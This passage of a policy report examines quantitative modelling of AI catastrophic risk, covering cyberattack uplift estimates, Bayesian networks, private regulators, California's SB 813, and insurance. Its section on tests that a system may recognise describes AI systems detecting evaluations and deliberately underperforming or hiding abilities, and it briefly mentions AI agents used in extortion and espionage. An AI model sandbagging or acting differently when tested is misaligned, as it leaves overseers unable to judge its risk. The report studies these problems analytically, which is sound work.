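2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a success.
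3. Estimate these numbers without AI, mainly from past incidents.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Draw values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and combine them, as in a reactor PRA.

The fifth step uses expert estimates where a PRA uses component failure rates. Reactor analysts can look up how often pumps fail to start, but no records show how an AI's score on programming puzzles affects a criminal's chance of success. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

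To test their reviewing process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities for a scenario without AI, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was a single trial, and it tested whether a reviewer would notice wrong figures about familiar attacks, not wrong forecasts of what AI will change.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends expert estimates and computer simulation when data are scarce. Simulation shows how uncertain inputs combine, but thousands of draws from an expert's guess contain no more evidence than the guess itself. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop report, Touzet and colleagues would also require firm guarantees against some unacceptable events and estimate probabilities only for the rest. The FAA's ban on catastrophic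 single failures is similar.

### Results for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six steps to nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, in which criminals lock a small or medium-sized company's files and demand a ransom. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make estimates in the roles of five experts.

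For the ransom scenario, the simulated experts' answers gave these worldwide losses in an average year:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that can solve all the tasks in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range in the first row is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator had set a limit of $500 million a year for this scenario, the most likely value would be well below the limit, but the 95th percentile would be 3.5 times the limit.

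Even this range may be too narrow. The human experts expected AI to increase the losses far more than the simulated experts did, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human answers had problems too. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the figure without AI.

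AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two. The simulated experts' answers suggested that the AI of the time might hinder highly skilled attackers. But part of the apparent fall in risk came from their uncertainty ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI. This lowered the average by removing some very high values.

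Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results are average losses, not probabilities of catastrophe. An average loss of $100 million a year could mean steady losses of that size or one $100 billion disaster every thousand years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates extreme events and suggest modelling them separately.

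### The probability of crossing a threshold

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a system's risk has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with links that show how each affects the probabilities of others. When there is new evidence about one quantity, a computer updates the rest. Analysts can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and can count an expert's opinion as equal to a certain number of observations.

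In an invented network with three parts, analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system would give attackers substantial help. If it would, they estimate a 60% chance that the risk is above the limit. If it would not, they estimate a 5% chance. The overall chance that the risk is above the limit is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%.

The analysts then give the system a difficult hacking test. They expect a system that would substantially help attackers to pass 90% of the time, and any other system to pass 20% of the time. The chance that the system's risk is above the limit rises to 34% if it passes and falls to 7% if it fails. The regulator still has to decide whether 7% is low enough.

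Such networks become hard to fill in as they grow. A quantity that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs 1,024 separate probabilities. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, the use of deceptive messages by attackers, but do not propose a definitive threshold.

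### A small misuse example

The main difficulties show up even in a very simple calculation. Suppose that people attempt a certain kind of attack several times a year, that an attempt must get through three steps, and that a successful attack occasionally causes severe harm. All the numbers are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success at each step | 20% | 40% |
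| Chance of success at all three steps | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Chance that a success causes severe harm | 1% | 1% |
| Severe events per year | 0.0008 (one in 1,250 years) | 0.0128 (one in 78 years) |

AI doubles the attempts and the chance of success at each step, which makes severe events 16 times as frequent.

Suppose the 40% is an average, because analysts think the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. If the figures for the three steps were unrelated, the average chance of completing all three would still be 6.4%. But an AI that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at the others, so the three figures are probably all low or all high. The chance of success is then either 0.1% or 34.3%, with an average of 17.2%. The expected frequency rises to one severe event in 29 years, even though the average for each step is still 40%.

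Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume such inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. Modelling the links is laborious, since five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. They also take all the values in each simulation run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay together. But they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though better odds would probably attract more people. If attempts in the example rose to 40 a year, the frequency of severe events would double again.

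The last input can matter even more. Suppose three experts put the chance that a successful attack causes severe harm at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. With the other inputs as in the table, these estimates correspond to one severe event every 780, 78 and 8 years, respectively. Their average is 3.7%, or one event in about 21 years, and the third expert's estimate accounts for 90% of that average. Without the third expert, the average would correspond to one event in 142 years. If the limit were one event in 100 years, the system would meet it only if that expert had not taken part.

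In the cyberattack study, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty. Better data on only one of them would therefore still leave a wide range.

### How far the comparison with reactors and aircraft holds

Reactor analysts also use expert judgement, and their early results were poor too. Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. More practice would probably improve AI risk models as well, but some of the differences come from the technology itself.

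Completeness uncertainty is much greater for a general-purpose AI system, which can do many things in many settings, than for a reactor, which has one main purpose and a limited number of ways its fuel can be damaged. In the SaferAI models, any route to harm the analysts left out has a probability of zero. Nine scenarios can't represent all serious cyberattacks. Researchers have even less evidence about accidents in which people lose control of an AI system, because there are no past cases.

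AI systems also lack components with stable failure rates. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from its generators, transformers and circuit breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can divide a modern neural network into parts in this way, and that its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. They compare modelling such a network to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

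The FAA's calculations exclude sabotage, but most of these AI risk models deal mainly with deliberate attacks. Unlike a flood, an attacker who meets a strong safeguard can look for another way in, so a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts in its first month may stop far fewer after a year. Defenders adapt too, which can make a risk estimate too high.

The AI systems being modelled improve quickly. On Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the cyberattack study, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20%, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. The study's figures for the best available AI are now more than a year old, so they describe weaker systems than attackers can use today.

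Attacks changed just as fast. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, but who directed much of the work. By that November, Anthropic had found an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. SaferAI's calculations start from an estimate of what attackers could do without AI. Analysts will also find this harder to estimate as AI becomes part of ordinary attacks.

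Jackson and colleagues conclude from the workshop that many current methods may produce lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it meets one. If the limit is one catastrophe in 100 years, an estimate of one in 50 years shows that the system exceeds it, since the missing scenarios can only add to the risk. But an estimate of one in 500 years doesn't show that the system meets the limit, because the missing scenarios could put the total over it.

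The lower-bound argument holds only if the included scenarios are not overestimated. The SaferAI models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not improve their protection in response. Both assumptions raise the estimate. For systems with effective safeguards, further work is needed to tell whether the total is too low or too high.

### Tests that a system may recognise

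Most of these methods rely on tests of what an AI system can do. Workshop participants were concerned about *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a system may detect signs of a test and behave differently as a result. It might perform worse on a dangerous task than it would in real use, or follow safety rules more strictly. Reactor analysts have no equivalent problem with their equipment data, because a pump doesn't work better when it is being inspected.

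The invented Bayesian network shows how much this can matter. In it, failing the hacking test lowered a system's chance of being above the limit from 16% to 7%, assuming that a system capable of substantially helping attackers would pass 90% of the time. If such a system recognises the test half the time, and always fails it when it does, its chance of passing falls to 45%. A failure then lowers the chance of being above the limit only from 16% to 13%. The test loses most of its value as evidence of safety, although a pass would still be a strong warning.

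Repeating the test would add little if the system recognised every version as a test. Analysts would also need to know how often the system recognises a test, and they can't learn this just by counting failures, because a system that hides an ability can produce the same result as one that lacks it. More realistic tests help, and the workshop participants welcomed a move towards open-ended exercises such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

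Jackson and colleagues note that when AI models serve as simulated experts, the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A more capable model might give biased answers about the risks of AI, and there are few real outcomes to check them against.

### Checking parts of the model

Researchers can test some of the steps without waiting for a catastrophe. In a controlled trial, or "uplift study", they give an AI system to one group of volunteers but not to another, then compare how well the two groups do on a task. In the misuse example, AI raised the chance of success at each step from 20% to 40%. A trial with 100 people in each group would usually measure that difference to within about 12 percentage points, which is much more precise than a guess between 10% and 70%.

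Trials are expensive and measure only existing systems. Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial of a top government hacking team attacking espionage targets. Trials also can't measure how often a successful attack would cause severe harm, the most uncertain input in the example.

Analysts can also check a model against the more common events it predicts. With AI, the example predicts about 1.3 successful attacks a year, most of them without severe harm. If that rate were right, the chance of seeing none in three years would be only about 2%. Murray and colleagues consider this an advantage of using numbers, because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, analysts know that something is wrong. But the check requires good incident records, and many of today's records do not show whether attackers used AI.

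Workshop participants also favoured using several models with different assumptions. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Analysts of AI catastrophes have no such track record, so they would have to choose the weights by judgement. As with the NRC's and operators' plant models, the models could agree because they share the same errors, but any differences in their results would show which assumptions matter most.

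Frequent updating would help with the speed of change. The participants generally wanted analysts to revise a model after important events, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates. SaferAI's method makes some updates quick. The experts have already given estimates for several levels of benchmark performance, so analysts can enter a new system's score without consulting them again. This stops working once systems can solve every task, because the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

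A model can also help compare safeguards before anyone trusts its overall estimate. Suppose one safeguard in the misuse example lowers the chance of success at each step from 40% to 30%, and another reduces attempts from 20 a year to 12. The first cuts the frequency of severe events by 58% and the second by 40%. The experts disagree most about the chance of severe harm, but the first safeguard is better whether that chance is 0.1% or 10%.

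Correlation between the steps can change which safeguard ranks higher. If anyone who managed the first step also managed the other two, the first safeguard would reduce the overall chance of success only from 40% to 30%, a cut of 25%, and the second safeguard would be better. Analysts who want to rank safeguards need to repeat the comparison with different assumptions about how the steps are linked.

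## Whether a licensed AI regulator could be held to a modelled target

Under a proposal called *regulatory markets*, governments would license private regulators to oversee AI companies and would judge those regulators by outcomes. If one required outcome were keeping the probability of catastrophe below a limit, governments would have to use a calculation to judge whether a regulator had met it.

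### The government sets outcomes and private regulators choose methods

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a system in which the government decides which outcomes regulation must achieve. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, develop methods for achieving those outcomes and apply for a licence. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch to another. The regulator can impose requirements on them and collect fines.

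Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets people who aren't accountable to voters decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their scheme, governments would set the acceptable level of risk and leave the technical work to licensed regulators, which would be private businesses able to attract investors and hire engineers away from AI companies. Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first version of the paper in 2019 and has since moved to Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee.

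In theory, private regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because each must achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its licence. This works only if the government can measure those outcomes. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could track the accident rates of self-driving cars, check random samples of bank transactions for money laundering, or test the software in drones by attacking it. Some outcomes for chatbots are just as easy to count. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which an AI service must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

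Clark and Hadfield offer no method for checking outcomes that are too rare to count. The nearest example in the 2026 article concerns biological weapons. A government would appoint a group of experts to license firms that do *red-teaming*, which means trying to get past an AI system's safeguards. A firm's work would have to justify "high confidence" that a system would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and might add specific metrics as they learned more. They would be judging tests and arguments, because nobody can count the attacks that a red team prevented, although Clark and Hadfield describe this as oversight of outcomes.

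If a regulator of self-driving cars were careless, its clients would soon have too many accidents, but a careless regulator of catastrophic risk would probably have a perfect record. Suppose each developer's probability of causing a catastrophe is limited to 10⁻⁴ per year, and ten developers all run at five times that limit for ten years. There is still about a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens, in which case the government would have no reason to revoke the regulator's licence.

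### Errors and incentives at two levels

Under a modelled target, the developer would give its private regulator test results, usage records and a description of its safeguards. The regulator would put these into a risk model and order more safeguards if the estimated risk was above the limit. The government would review the regulator's results when deciding whether to renew the regulator's licence.

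Suppose a system's true probability of catastrophe is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, three times the limit. The developer's tests overstate how well one safeguard works, which halves the estimate. The regulator then makes an optimistic assumption about attackers, which halves it again. The government sees an estimate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the system passes. Either error alone would have left the estimate at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, above the limit.

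The developer wants to release its system, and the regulator wants the developer's fees. If the regulator reports a high risk, the developer has to pay for more safeguards or delay the release, but it can instead switch to another regulator.

An unsafe system can pass even if every regulator is honest. Suppose there are five regulators, and each has a 30% chance of underestimating an unsafe system's risk by enough to pass it. If their errors are independent and the developer can ask all five, the chance that at least one passes the system is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the developer hires that one. Clark and Hadfield want switching regulators to be easy, because the threat of losing clients pushes regulators to improve. But when the government can't measure the outcome, easy switching also helps developers find the regulator with the most optimistic model.

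Clark and Hadfield themselves warn about the example of credit rating agencies, private companies that grade how likely a bond is to default. Since the 1970s the agencies have charged the companies whose bonds they grade. American regulations made many investors depend on the grades, so a company that paid for a good one was in effect buying permission to sell its bonds. In 2008 whole classes of mortgage securities fell very quickly from the top grade to junk. After errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, the agency recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

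A 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets, more power over credit rating agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or the procedures behind them. The commission could threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, but the threat was weak because so many other rules relied on the agency's ratings. An AI regulator's estimates of catastrophe would be much harder to check than credit ratings, because bonds default often enough for anyone to compare ratings with results within a few years.

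Clark and Hadfield conclude that regulatory markets need strong public oversight, with a proper budget, limits on market share and a credible threat to revoke licences. They add that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies, and that regulators have a reason to expose competitors who cheat. The advantage of having fewer bodies to oversee is smaller for the most advanced AI, which only a few companies develop. Hadfield and Clark say that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if there were only two or three such companies.

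The second advantage could be valuable if regulators can see one another's calculations. But a government that can't observe the outcome must examine the methods, and the scheme was meant to relieve it of most of that work. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical experts of their own.

### The law in late 2026

California considered something close to a regulatory market, then adopted a weaker version, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Under the original bill, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems if the bodies' plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". In a lawsuit over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

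By June 2026 the bill instead created a state commission that would write an "advanced safety standard". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have applied the standard. An IVO would have needed to be able to verify that a system's risk was appropriate, given its purpose and the severity and likelihood of possible harm. The commission could have turned that requirement into a numerical limit. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for every use of AI. The final law has neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

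Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text, which has these main provisions:

- By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. The law gives no deadline for designating the first one.
- Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods.
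- An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.
- No company has to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as evidence but does not decide the case.

The law sets no numerical limit on risk and doesn't give the agency the information it would need to enforce one. Each IVO must send an annual report that summarises its methods and any changes to its funding and governance, but the report need not include the risks the IVO found. The agency must consider suspending an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. An estimate that was ten times too low could count as incompetence, but only if someone discovered the error.

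The ban on payment by results stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable assessment, but not from hiring a different IVO the following year.

The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the law takes effect on January 1. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law creates the compulsory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed. The formal model of regulatory markets in *Both eyes open* (2023) assumes a government strong enough to make AI companies use at least one regulator before deploying advanced systems. SB 813 does not give California that power.

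In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major developers of the most advanced AI to hire independent auditors every year. According to the Assembly Committee, the bill that the legislature passed covers large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need. They report on the developer's internal controls, whether it has substantially complied with the law, and any significant departures from it. State officials can read the full reports, and the public gets summaries.

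Compliance includes following the developer's own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor therefore does not need to estimate how much risk remains to find that a developer followed its plan.

Other states are trying or considering the IVO model. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs, and that Virginia has ordered a study. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it submitted to an IVO's verification.

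Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under it, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to retain one to check their compliance and assess whether their safeguards were adequate. A successor, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House in July and would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal officials. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

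Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, hopes IVOs will do more than audit compliance. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom staff member compares their work to a crash test. Engineers can stage a realistic car crash and measure what happens to the dummy, but while an IVO can stage an attempt to get dangerous help from an AI system, it can't stage the catastrophe that might follow.

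### What outside assessors can see

A private regulator can only calculate the risk of a system it can examine. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security. In autumn 2026, two developers began letting some outsiders see much more.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

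OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

An assessor who works inside a company can read the original test results, ask why engineers abandoned a test and notice a result that is missing from the official report. With this access, the assessor could correct many of the inputs that the developer supplied for a risk model.

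The access also has limits that matter for a modelled target. If the agreed scope leaves out part of the risk, such as theft of the system itself, the calculated total will be too low unless someone else covers that part. A redaction that protects a trade secret may also remove the number a second analyst needs to repeat the calculation. Because new systems appear every few months, even a short delay could mean that a report describes a system the developer has already replaced. These arrangements also depend on the companies' agreement, whereas a bank cannot refuse its examiners access.

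Access also leaves open who should pay the assessors. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object to developers assessing themselves in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, but an assessor who depends on a developer's fees has some of the same interests. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed making independent evaluation mandatory, with governments funding evaluators or arranging pooled funding so that they don't depend on any one developer. It also wanted evaluators to see unredacted risk reports and to publish any disagreement with the developer's view of the overall risk. A government could compare those disagreements across companies, which the annual reports under SB 813 would not allow.

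### Two regulators and one system

Suppose that two private regulators assess the same AI system against a limit of 10⁻⁴ catastrophes per year. Regulator A reports 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit. Regulator B reports 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit. All the numbers are invented, and both regulators use the same simple model of deliberate misuse:

| | Regulator A | Regulator B | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
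| Serious attempts per year to misuse the system | 10 | 10 | Incident records, which are often incomplete |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 1% | 2% | Simulated attempts |
| Chance that it then leads to a successful attack | 5% | 10% | Controlled trials, for some steps |
| Chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe | 1% | 2.5% | No direct test |
| **Catastrophes per year** | **5 × 10⁻⁵** | **5 × 10⁻⁴** | |

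The tenfold difference comes from three modest disagreements about inputs, and a reasonable expert could defend any of the values used. The totals alone don't show which regulator did better work. A may be lenient, but B may have chosen a cautious value for every input, or may earn money by selling extra safeguards.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help decide between A and B, because the chance of ten years without one is 99.95% if A is right and 99.5% if B is right.

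The government can learn more from the steps people can test. Suppose it pays a third party to make 2,000 simulated attempts to get past the safeguards. A's model predicts about 20 successes and B's predicts about 40. A result of 38 successes would be hundreds of times more likely under B's figure than under A's. Replacing A's 1% with 2% raises A's total to 10⁻⁴, which is exactly the limit.

A trial might then show that A was right about the next step, and that only 5% of those attempts would lead to a successful attack. Whether the system passes now depends entirely on the last input. A's 1% gives a total of 10⁻⁴, which just passes, while B's 2.5% gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which fails. No test can show which figure is right, so the government has to decide which to use or how cautious to be.

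To judge the regulators themselves, the government would need to know more than their final inputs:

- **Earlier results.** If A first calculated 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then revised three assumptions, all downwards, the government should ask why. A would have to keep a record of every run, and ideally fix its assumptions before seeing the total.
- **Other clients.** One low estimate may reflect a safe system. If A's estimates are several times lower than other regulators' for every system they have both assessed, the cause is probably A's model.
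- **Predictions of common events.** A regulator that usually underestimates common events, such as how many users get past a minor safeguard each month, deserves less trust about rare ones.
- **The source of each input.** If both regulators took the number of attempts from the developer, their agreement on it is not independent confirmation.

The government could easily reward the wrong regulator. Under B's model, the developer must cut the risk by a factor of five, for example by strengthening its safeguards until only 0.4% of attempts get past them, while under A's model it can release the system unchanged. If the government checks only whether each client's calculated risk is below 10⁻⁴, both regulators keep their licences. B's client has a safer system but higher costs, so it has a good reason to move to A.

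### Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer

A government could assign assessors at random, with developers paying into a common fund. A developer could then no longer look for the most optimistic regulator. In the example with five honest regulators, each had a 30% chance of passing an unsafe system. Suppose that each also has a 70% chance of passing a safe one:

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe system passes | Chance that a safe system passes |
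|---|---|---|
| Developer needs one pass from any of five regulators | 83% | 99.8% |
| One regulator, chosen at random | 30% | 70% |
| Two regulators, chosen at random, must both pass it | 9% | 49% |

Random assignment is attractive because officials can use it without understanding the models. The main objection is that it removes the competition that regulatory markets depend on. A firm that invents a better method wins no extra clients, so investors have less reason to fund it. A government could restore some of the reward for good work by giving more assignments to firms whose predictions about common events prove accurate.

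Competition between the regulators may be weak anyway. England and Wales have had a similar scheme for lawyers since 2007, with nine approved regulators. Clark and Hadfield found little innovation in regulation there, partly because each regulator is tied to a professional title and lawyers can't easily switch. An AI scheme might also have too few qualified assessors for random assignment to make much difference, and it cannot correct an error that all the assessors share.

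A second body could instead rerun the first regulator's calculation. If a system must pass both, this is the third rule in the table, which reduces false passes the most but also rejects half of the safe systems. Its 9% false-pass rate assumes that the two regulators make independent errors. One misleading test from the developer could fool both, so the rerun is much more useful if the second body can collect some of its own data.

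One way to reject fewer safe systems is to investigate a disagreement instead of automatically failing the system. In the example of A and B, the simulated attempts would be a good place to start.

A cheaper variant already exists for medical devices. Several countries accept audits by private organisations that device makers pay, and officials observe some of those audits. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers. Clark and Hadfield thought it promising but too new to judge. Officials can see whether a medical device auditor follows the standard, but they could do the same for AI only if there were a standard for calculating catastrophic risk.

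### A public model and prescribed inputs

A public authority could use its own reference model to check each regulator's results, as the NRC does with reactor operators. If the authority's model gave 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the system that A and B assessed, A would have to explain why its result was six times lower. Regulators would also have to state their results in comparable terms.

Hadfield and Clark's case for private regulators starts from the government's lack of expertise, but the government could still build a reference model of its own, because that model can be much cruder than the ones it is used to check. It only has to reveal large differences, and officials can then ask for the evidence behind them.

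The harder problem is that AI systems change faster than reactors. A year-old reference model could miss the most dangerous new uses, and a regulator that correctly included them would appear too strict. If the reference model were public, developers could also design their safeguards around the risks it contained. Keeping some of its tests secret would help. Clark and Hadfield similarly suggest that private regulators could keep a set of attacks hidden from their clients.

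Prescribing inputs requires less work. The government could set the one input that A and B cannot test, the chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe. If it chose the cautious value of 2.5%, A's original result would rise to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ and the system would miss the target under both models. The regulators' results would still differ by a factor of four, but only because of steps that someone can at least partly test.

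The best argument for this design is that the least certain number is also the easiest to manipulate, and that elected governments should decide how cautious to be when evidence is lacking. The drawback is that developers get no credit for improving anything whose value the government has prescribed. A developer that helped hospitals detect an attack earlier might make a catastrophe less likely, but its calculated risk would stay at 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. If the prescribed value is far too cautious, every system may fail to meet the target, and the government will come under pressure to replace the value with a convenient one.

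### Releasing a system in stages

Regulators who disagree about a full release may agree about a smaller one. Suppose the developer first offers the system only to selected customers, and this reduces serious attempts at misuse to 1% of what a full release would attract. B's estimate then falls from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, well below the limit of 10⁻⁴. B would accept a release that attracted up to a fifth of the full number of attempts, which would put its estimate at the limit, so the government could allow a release of that size without deciding which regulator is right.

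Meanwhile, the developer can collect evidence and correct weak safeguards, and the government can stop the expansion if either model's predictions turn out to be wrong. This is probably the most practical way to use two conflicting estimates.

The early stages would produce little direct evidence about serious misuse, though. Even if B is right, a fifth of the full number of attempts would lead to only one breach of the safeguards in 25 years. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulated attempts and minor misuse. Selected customers also behave differently from criminals, so a first stage with few incidents would be weak evidence about a general release.

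Some risks do not grow with the number of customers. A thief needs to steal the system only once, and a system that its developer uses internally could cause harm before any customer sees it. Staging also works only while the developer can still withdraw the system, so it does not suit a developer that publishes a system for anyone to download.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

The AI Frontiers article, which the Institute for Law & AI has republished, objects to IVOs because developers would usually choose and pay them. It proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. Unlike an IVO, which keeps its fee even if it underestimates the risk, an insurer that makes this mistake loses its own money.

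The institute (LawAI) argues that insurers can act as private regulators when their customers have too little reason to be careful. For example, someone who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but isn't paid for that. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents, so it has more reason to pay for prevention.

Suppose an insurer covers $10 billion of damage from the AI system in the example. The expected payout is $500,000 a year if A is right and $5 million if B is right. An insurer that relies on A's estimate when B is right will charge far too little, so its owners have a reason to test the inputs before it sells the policy. A regulator working for a fee might leave those inputs untested.

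But the insurer would probably not discover its mistake from experience. Even if B is right, there is a 99.5% chance that it pays nothing in ten years. During that time it would look more efficient than competitors that charged the correct price, and its managers might have collected their bonuses and left. Developers would also tend to buy from the insurer with the lowest quote, which would often be the one with the most optimistic model.

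*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, also points out that insurers often don't know which AI models their customers use, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop ways to verify customers' security. Mandatory insurance might therefore increase the demand for independent assessors without replacing them.

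In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman defend a central role for government. They argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for which harms, and that only a government that answers to voters can legitimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. In their proposal, the government would choose the outcomes, license several IVOs to verify them, and revoke the licence of any that misled it or fell behind the technology. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so he has a stake in the IVO model.

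Their second point is a serious problem for using insurance instead of a safety goal, because insurers price risk without necessarily limiting it. If a system had a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected payout would be $100 million a year. A large developer could afford a premium of that size and release the system, even though its risk was 100 times the limit in the example. To prevent this, a government would still have to set a limit and check that systems met it.

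Hadfield and Freedman's defence is less convincing on how the government would check. They list "risk thresholds" among the outcomes that a government can specify, alongside emissions and accident rates. Inspectors can measure emissions and count accidents, but for a threshold on catastrophic risk the government would have to judge the IVO's model. The power to revoke a licence is of little use until someone can show that the model is wrong. Insurance could complement government-set limits, since an insurer's refusal to cover a system could prompt officials to re-examine an IVO's low estimate.

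Catastrophe bonds would avoid the danger that an insurer runs out of money. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors put up the money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. If an event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, their money covers the loss. A regulator could make such bonds a condition of a licence. The payments investors demanded would also give the government another indication of the risk, though they could not be converted directly into a probability because investors want extra compensation for uncertainty.

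Insurance and bonds both cover only a limited sum. If the catastrophe in the example caused $1 trillion of damage, the $10 billion policy would pay for 1% of it, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the rest. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover disasters itself and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. The government has more money than any insurer, but it would still need a model to set the fee. Trout acknowledges that even governments could not pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence.
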